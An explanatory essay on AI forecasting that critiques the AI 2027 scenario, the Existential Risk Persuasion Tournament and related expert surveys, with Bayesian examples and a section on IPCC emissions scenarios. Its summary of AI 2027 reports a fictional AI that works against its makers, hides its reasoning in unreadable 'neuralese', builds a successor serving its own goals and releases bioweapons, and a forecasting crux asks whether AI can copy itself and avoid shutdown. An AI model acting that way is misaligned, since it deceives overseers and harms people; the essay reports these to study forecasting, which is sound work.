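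Writing forwards like this doesn't necessarily produce the most likely story. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of regulating a technology and a 40 percent chance of leaving it alone. Regulation could take three equally likely forms, while leaving the technology alone leads to only one result. An author who picks the most likely event at each step will write about one form of regulation, a story with a probability of 20 percent, even though the story without regulation has a probability of 40 percent. Starting again from the beginning gives authors a chance to notice such cases, but they may still miss some.

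Kokotajlo had already written a rougher scenario in August 2021, covering the years to 2026. It correctly included American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though AI 2027 says it also got many things wrong. One good scenario is some evidence of skill, but people are more likely to hear about a forecaster's successful scenarios than the failed ones.

Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that the events in *AI 2027* were his best guess and that he hadn't chosen them to entertain or to prove a point. Alexander did rewrite the text to entertain, and the experiments on vivid stories suggest that his rewriting may have raised readers' estimates without giving them new evidence.

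### From coding assistants to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

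| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents that can order a meal or add up expenses, but often fail |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 writes code better than the best human programmer, and the multiplier reaches 4 |
| June 2027 | The multiplier reaches 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher, and the multiplier reaches about 50 |
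| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that Agent-4 may be working against the company |
| December 2027 | AI becomes much better than the best person at every mental task |

After the leak, a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals and gains the trust of the American government. Robot factories spread, and economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold within a few years. American and Chinese AI systems then agree to build a joint replacement, supposedly to keep the peace, and the replacement releases biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control.

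AI 2027 reaches its race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, it chooses the outcome first, then looks for the most likely way to reach it from the same starting point. The slowdown ending therefore resembles the entries in the 2022 worldbuilding contest, whose rules required a good future. It can show what a good outcome might need, but the inclusion of both endings doesn't mean they are equally likely.

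### The most likely year and the median year

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland and their co-authors describe the scenario as "something like our mode" and put their median dates for AGI somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely value, which can fall well before the median. In this invented forecast for the arrival of some technology, they are three years apart:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the year |
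|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 16% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| 2031 | 6% | 57% |
| 2032 | 5% | 62% |
| 2033 | 4% | 66% |
| 2034 | 3% | 69% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 31% | |

The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2030. Forecasts of new technologies often have this lopsided shape, because an invention can't arrive before today but can be delayed for decades. Someone with this forecast could reasonably set a story in 2027 while giving an 80 percent chance that the technology won't arrive by the end of that year.

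The median can also change while the mode stays the same. If the forecaster moves three percentage points from each of 2028, 2029 and 2030 to the last row, the median becomes 2032, but 2027 is still the most likely single year.

Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Alexander announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the story, a "superhuman coder" exists by March 2027. This is an AI that can do all the programming of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median for it was 2030. In mid-2025, a team member replied to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an outside check of the story, that the authors' medians ranged from roughly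 2028 to 2033.

The authors' position was coherent, but the title made it easy to misunderstand. In November 2025 they added a note near the top of the scenario to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

### A curve that reaches infinity

AI 2027 bases its dates partly on a model of how quickly AI is learning to do longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a programming task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 projects that if the doublings keep getting faster, by March 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person years. It also estimates how much harder real programming is than METR's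 tests.

The best-known criticism of the model came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal, and much of it concerned this acceleration. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

On such a curve, AI's current ability has little effect on the forecast. Going from a horizon of 15 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings, or about 30 months. Starting from a horizon 16 times shorter, about one minute, would require four more doublings but add less than four months, compared with 16 months if every doubling took four months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much faster each doubling is assumed to be than the last, which a few years of data could not establish.

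An AI that outperformed people on programming tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the idea is less absurd than it sounds. The criticism is stronger as an objection to how precise the dates looked. Titotal also found that a curve displayed with the scenario didn't match the model. The authors later acknowledged that they had generated the curve incorrectly and replaced it with an actual result from the model. In July 2025 they revised the forecast, making its median a year and a half later but keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. In December they published a new model.

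### Later dates, then earlier ones

By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after full automation, and Lifland expected it about two years after. Both had moved their estimates to later dates during 2025.

The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that AI agents had improved at coding faster than it had expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for full automation from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change rested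 on his judgment about what the test measures, and someone else could keep the requirement at three years after seeing the same model.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) relied less on time horizons by also using AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up work, as evidence. In its model, uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially while full automation is still far off. For example, if AI now doubles the speed of coding and uplift minus one doubles every six months, coding in two years will be 17 times as fast as it would be without AI. A forecaster still has to decide how much uplift would amount to full automation.

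Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model of how a transformation would happen and co-wrote the story, but they still disagree about when it would happen. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND report, describe such disagreement as common in the field, where people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### Can such a detailed story be worth believing?

The obvious objection to *AI 2027* is that it contains too many specific events to be likely. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 16 percent chance of being the decisive year, as in the invented forecast, and, if it is, even odds to each of four further events: China steals a leading model, AI systems reason in a form people can't read, one of them plots against its makers, and the people in charge keep using it. The chance of all five is 1 percent, before counting the story's dates or smaller details.

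AI 2027 describes its story as one of many possible futures. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted it to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific case is useful even if that case is unlikely. The story is meant to represent many similar paths, and its concrete claims let people check later who was right.

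A story can represent similar paths only if changing its details doesn't change the result much. Some details in *AI 2027* clearly meet this condition. For example, *AI 2027* names the type of contract that the Defense Department signs with OpenBrain, but nothing important depends on the type, and the scenario says in a footnote that it was chosen only to be specific.

Other details matter more. In the story, Agent-3 and its successors reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of written English. The authors suggest substitutes that would have a similar effect, such as an artificial language. But they think AI might still reason in mostly honest English when it begins to automate research. People could then notice its bad intentions much more easily, and the authors say the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The committee's vote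 matters even more, since two members could reverse it by changing sides. The story therefore represents a fairly wide range of futures in which AI speeds up AI research, but a much narrower range in which this ends in human extinction.

In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027. The authors regard this as roughly their median guess for that stage, but think the stage could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

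It is mainly the early chapters of AI 2027 that people can check later. AI 2027 says its forecasts through 2026 are much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extend existing trends. In the chapters on late 2027, its authors are guessing at the strategies of machines smarter than people, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. If the early chapters come true, that is stronger evidence for the trends than for the rebellion and the takeover.

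Critics can make checkable predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which considers the scenario far off the mark, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. People may disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" or "scary". Even if these predictions clearly came true, that would be only modest evidence against the scenario's authors, because their medians already implied that its main events would more likely than not happen later than the story has them.

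### Sixty-five percent of the predicted pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first chapters with what happened. For each quantity, they estimated a pace of progress, where 100 percent means as fast as in the story. If growth that takes six months in the story actually takes nine, the pace is 6/9, or 67 percent.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
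|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they put progress at about 65 percent of the story's pace. The figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do, so they averaged within categories first, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Their choice made their own story look less accurate, so it was probably not self-serving.

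The grade for time horizons depends on the curve used for comparison. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 66 percent of the pace of the faulty curve originally shown to readers.

The lowest grade, 17 percent, was for uplift in AI research. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade is low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. A METR experiment had found that programmers working on open-source software took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, so the authors concluded that they had overestimated uplift from the start. As an invented example, suppose they had expected the speed-up to grow from 20 percent to 40 percent during the year, and it actually grew from 5 percent to 23 percent. The increase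 would be 18 percentage points, close to the 20 they expected. Measured from their original starting point, though, the speed-up would have grown only from 20 percent to 23 percent, which is 15 percent of the expected increase.

The story's dates can be adjusted by dividing the time since publication by the grade, 0.65. The year 2027 runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing gives 32 to 51 months, so the events of that year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, and when they account for this, their model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations assume that the story is right about everything except its speed.

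Outside checks were more favorable on the benchmarks. *Checking in on AI-2027* points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82 percent on SWE-bench Verified in late September 2025, only three points below the story's figure and about a month late. An AI system also passed the predicted 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, about a month late. However, a commenter on the July check argued that OSWorld's scoring probably has serious problems.

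The grades have also changed since February. In the same Second Thoughts discussion, the grader said that revenue had moved further ahead of the story and the leading company's valuation was now about on track.

Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 also held up, but some were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their account of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. A reader of the grading added that nobody can yet grade the claims about whether AI systems truly share their makers' goals, though both of the story's endings depend on those claims.

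Even an accurate forecast of 2025 would have been limited evidence for the story as a whole, because someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of human-level AI can expect fast progress on them and still expect human-level AI to take a long time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Still, Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. For example, if the progress seen in 2025 had an 80 percent chance given an AI takeoff by 2028 and a 60 percent chance otherwise, someone who had given the takeoff a 20 percent chance should raise it only to 25 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that, even at the end of 2026, anyone will be able to say with high confidence whether the takeoff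 will begin in 2027.

### Scenarios chosen without likelihoods

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, developed a set of AI scenarios over the same period as *AI 2027* and consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. To cover many different futures, its researchers chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models. These conditions have 512 (2⁹) combinations. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

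The researchers considered giving each story a likelihood but decided against it, because they wanted policymakers to think about every possibility and the decisions leading to it. The number of stories of each kind is not a measure of how likely that kind is. For example, the researchers left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because they considered these futures less useful for planning, not because they considered them unlikely. Leaving out one such pair of conditions removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, so a reader who counted the remaining stories would overestimate the danger of publishing models.

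In CFG's scenarios, the computing power of the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in those where progress levels off and 3.5 in those where AI takes off. These are conditional forecasts, and combining them into a single expected growth rate would require a probability for each scenario, which CFG chose not to give. *AI 2027* comes with its authors' probabilities for when AI will reach certain abilities, but it describes only one route to them in detail, with two endings.

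## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its successors

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave different dates even after writing AI 2027 together. In 2022, Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and others began testing whether longer and better organised argument can bring forecasters closer to agreement. In their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October that year, they paid people to change one another's minds about threats to humanity. The organising team later became the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the economists' survey.

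### Four rounds of forecasts

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, most of whom studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Everyone estimated the chances of a catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant at least 10 percent of the world's people dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Participants also answered some of 45 questions about nearer events, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

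*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

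Rewarding accuracy is difficult when a question won't be resolved until 2100, or when the outcome would leave nobody alive to be paid. The organisers used an ordinary scoring rule for questions due by 2030. For later questions, they rewarded forecasters for coming close to the median forecast of participants they hadn't interacted with. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

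| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI, before discussion | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI, after discussion | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

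The rows on AI and nuclear weapons show forecasts from experts on each subject. The superforecasters' final median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, including extinction, was about 2.1 percent, and the AI experts' was several times higher.

Superforecasters and experts agreed about asteroids, for which there is a long record of past impacts. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander noticed the same pattern in other questions. The two groups gave similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies, but disagreed about things that had never happened, where base rates were missing and their priors mattered most.

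On AI extinction, the gap between the experts and the superforecasters narrowed during discussion from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The experts' probability estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and 8 times at the end. Karger was reluctant to credit persuasion even for this narrowing, because news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

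The low numbers may also depend heavily on how the question was asked. When the organisers asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2 percent. They then showed the same people a list of events with known low probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Some people had picked the lowest probability on the list. By 2024 nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. They are more used to thinking about such risks, so the effect would probably be smaller, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the roughly eightfold difference between 0.38 and 3 percent.

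### Persuasion spread over 59 questions

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, described the experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023). The discussions lasted nearly three months, but he thought they produced little after the first couple of weeks. The organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over 59 questions, but he wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also had trouble finding new comments on the website. Towards the end, his team spent a good deal of time reading other teams' summaries, which rarely contained anything important that it had missed.

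Many of the superforecasters McCluskey met thought recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI would ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the person had other, similar doubts that they never got around to discussing.

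McCluskey's largest change of mind concerned natural extinction. He raised his estimate from 0.01 percent to 2 percent, a 200-fold increase, after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count. Support theory predicts that estimates rise when someone spells out a neglected possibility, but it doesn't establish whether the new estimate is better.

Agreement also does not show that discussion has improved a forecast. McCluskey reports that the experts lowered their forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' figure. By the summer of 2023 he had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model from Anthropic. Others had probably persuaded the experts to abandon a better forecast.

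He also doubted the experts' expertise because he had noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning. He counted 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 experts on other subjects on the question about extinction from AI, and guessed that the imbalance put mild pressure on the AI experts to conform. A commenter on the Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Some selection went the other way. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the risks were negligible.

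### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the researchers tried again with fewer people, this time covering only AI risk and using video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It had recruited 22 people because they disagreed about that risk. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

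Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
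|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap stayed so wide. Estimates moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

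The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The pair of participants the Institute used as typical had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to reduce that gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5 percent. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, even though people often argue about them.

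Both groups expected AI to become highly capable and thought it could eventually do serious harm. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. These outcomes included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so part of the agreement comes from the broader definition. But the groups disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

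A sceptic could therefore find a story like AI 2027 believable for some later century and still give it almost no chance in this one. If they were asked only about 2100, their forecast would look like that of someone who rejected the story altogether.

The Institute traced much of the disagreement to worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, such as the spread of humans across the continents, when many large mammals died out. Both starting points are base rates drawn from different sets of past cases, and no fact about AI in 2023 could show which set AI belongs to. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics distrusted such arguments but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

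### Why equal updates leave people far apart

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a forecaster. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25 percent is 1 to 3, because the event has one chance of happening for every three of not happening:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The old odds are the prior.

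The sceptics gave about a 1 percent chance that METR or a similar body would find the dangerous abilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if it did, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. In odds, 1 to 999 would become about 1 to 99, so they were treating the finding as about ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Suppose that a concerned forecaster at 25 percent and a sceptic at 0.1 percent agree completely about the strength of each piece of evidence:

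| Likelihood ratio | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.2% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 25% | 0.1% | 25 |
| 10 | 77% | 1% | 76 |
| 100 | 97% | 9% | 88 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 91% | 9 |

In every row, the concerned forecaster's odds are 333 times the sceptic's, and both have followed the rule perfectly. Yet alarming evidence with a ratio of 10 triples the gap between them in percentage points, and reassuring evidence of the same strength almost closes it. So a change in this gap doesn't show that either side has persuaded the other or that anyone has been stubborn.

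With enough shared evidence, the two will eventually agree. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024, which takes the sceptic to about even odds. Election and weather forecasters routinely get such evidence as their questions resolve. Extinction happens at most once, so evidence about it has to be indirect.

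Real forecasters also disagree about likelihood ratios. Someone who trusts long theoretical arguments might give a good one a ratio of 5, while someone who thinks clever people can construct such arguments for almost anything would give it a ratio close to 1 and barely change their forecast on hearing it again. The study's participants therefore had two reasons to keep disagreeing: they started from different priors, and they disagreed about what counts as evidence.

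### What would count as a failure to update

A forecaster fails to update when they change their odds by less than their own likelihood ratio requires. Suppose METR reports the dangerous abilities tomorrow. A sceptic who had promised to move from 0.1 percent to 1 percent but stays put has failed to update, unless some other news points the other way. Deciding afterwards that the finding was never important is the same failure. So it helps to write down conditional forecasts in advance, and Tetlock used such commitments when he measured how little his hedgehogs changed their views.

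There is also a check that doesn't require waiting. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the forecaster would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely those answers are. The Institute gives the example of a concerned participant at 25 percent who considers a crux with a 20 percent chance of coming true. If it does, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and otherwise it rises to 29.7:

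0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

Someone who expects the coming years to be alarming on balance should already be more alarmed.

By these standards, participants did not necessarily fail by leaving their forecasts unchanged for three months, since people who already know the other side's arguments have nothing new to update on. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) are less charitable in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about distant dates but not about near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

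The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects a danger in the 2040s would still make ordinary forecasts for 2024. It is harder to excuse participants for misjudging other people's views, which they had months to read.

Other people's forecasts are evidence too. Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 percent, and after reading the tournament's results he lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent. That cut his odds by between a third and a half, so he treated the participants' combined opinion as fairly weak evidence. He said their arguments, as McCluskey reported them, had not impressed him. In the follow-up study, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether respected peers would change their minds by 2030.

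### How the first questions resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had known outcomes (the organisers count each date separately). AI had advanced faster than either group expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
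|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four, though they too had thought each outcome less likely than not.

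The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that field.

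The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

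### A panel that forecasts every month

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since June 2025, the Institute has asked a panel of experts new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours and use 7 percent of US electricity by 2030. On average, the experts gave a 23 percent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28 percent to slow progress. The heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029.

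Murphy and colleagues divided the variation in the forecasts into two parts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49 percent, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other 51 percent. The split would be even, for example, if a typical expert's forecast had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the experts' central forecasts also had a standard deviation of 10 points. In the economists' survey, disagreement made up only about a sixth of the variation in growth forecasts. People seem to disagree more about AI and its uses than about economic growth, although the questions and the method of measuring the split differed between the two studies.

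A median does not show how widely experts disagree. A quarter of the experts expected more than half of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter expected less than 10 percent.

A median date for AGI can also mislead if forecasters gave it on the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. Suppose an expert thinks AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and gives a median date of 2050 if it does. The expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 50 percent, or 40 percent, so the unconditional median is some years later.

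The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of math problems like those a doctoral student might spend several days solving. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on its first three tiers by 2030. Only 23 percent expected a score of at least 90 percent, which Murphy and colleagues count as saturating the test. The tournament's experts had underestimated AI's scores on three other tests, so the panel's median may also be too low.

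### What the misses imply for 2100

The tournament's AI results are evidence about whether its AI experts or its superforecasters have the more accurate picture of AI, and Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Averaging the groups' final medians, 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters, gives a probability of AI extinction by 2100 of about 1.7 percent. The four AI results are far from independent, since they all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Treating them as a single result, to which the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent, yields a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in the experts' favor, compared with about 65 if the results were independent. A ratio of 2.5 raises the probability that the experts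 have the better picture to 72 percent, and the estimate of extinction to about 2.3 percent.

That calculation assumes that people who foresaw the test scores also judge extinction risk better, and sceptics dispute this. Extinction would require AI systems to acquire dangerous goals, overcome human resistance and reach even remote populations, and a mathematics score is little evidence about any of those. The tournament gives the sceptics some support, because short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, and the people who were more and less worried about AI had made similar short-term forecasts. However, 38 outcomes on many subjects are a weak test, and exponential growth looks much like slow growth near its start.

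People worried about AI can reply that speed is central to the disagreement. The sceptics in the follow-up study accepted a 30 percent chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years, but spread that risk across the centuries. If AI keeps advancing faster than they expect, more of the risk should fall before 2100. Their median timetable leaves at least 350 years between AI that outperforms people in most work and AI that takes over as the main force in the world. Forecasting errors of this kind make such a long delay harder to defend.

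How far superforecasters should move because of this depends partly on how much they think AGI would raise the risk of extinction. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave a median of 1 percent for human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The same people's median for extinction caused by AI, without that condition, had been 0.225 percent. By those figures, even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate only to about 1 percent, a third of the AI experts' figure. AGI in 2030 might justify a higher estimate than AGI in 2069, because it would leave less time to prepare and more years in which something could go wrong. But raising their estimate much above 1 percent would require evidence about how AI behaves once it is that capable. The test scores that have surprised them so far are evidence only about how soon that will happen.

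## Climate emissions scenarios and the dispute over giving them probabilities

The tournaments required a number for every question, even human extinction. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, instead published 40 detailed scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. Many users of the scenarios needed probabilities and supplied their own, some openly and some without realizing it.

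### Four stories and forty sets of numbers

The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* first identified the main drivers of emissions, then set out four storylines, short accounts of how the century might unfold. Six modelling teams worked out what the storylines would mean for energy use and emissions. They used common figures for population and economic output in 26 scenarios and tried different readings of the same storylines in the other 14.

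| Storyline | Society and economy | Population |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Very rapid growth and new technology, with poorer regions catching up | Peaks in mid-century, then falls |
| A2 | Self-reliant regions, with slower and more uneven growth | Rises throughout |
| B1 | A shift to services, information and clean technology, with global cooperation | Peaks in mid-century, then falls |
| B2 | Local solutions to environmental problems, with moderate growth | Rises throughout, but more slowly than in A2 |

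None of the scenarios includes new policies to limit climate change, though they assume some other government action, such as measures against sulphur pollution.

The IPCC didn't assign probabilities to its emissions scenarios because it thought the system that produces emissions was too complex and poorly understood to predict accurately. It also expected people to disagree about which storyline was most likely. It chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one that readers could take as the most likely, and it didn't call any scenario "business as usual". It also warned users not to judge likelihood by counting scenarios, since an emissions level isn't likely just because many of the 40 scenarios arrive at it.

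Like the first scenario planners, the writers wanted people to take unfamiliar futures seriously. They thought the world of 2100 was as hard to imagine as the world of 2000 had been at the end of the 19th century, so they asked readers not to judge the storylines only by extending current trends. But they left out surprises, as well as disasters their models could not easily handle, so even the full set of scenarios covered only part of the range of possible futures.

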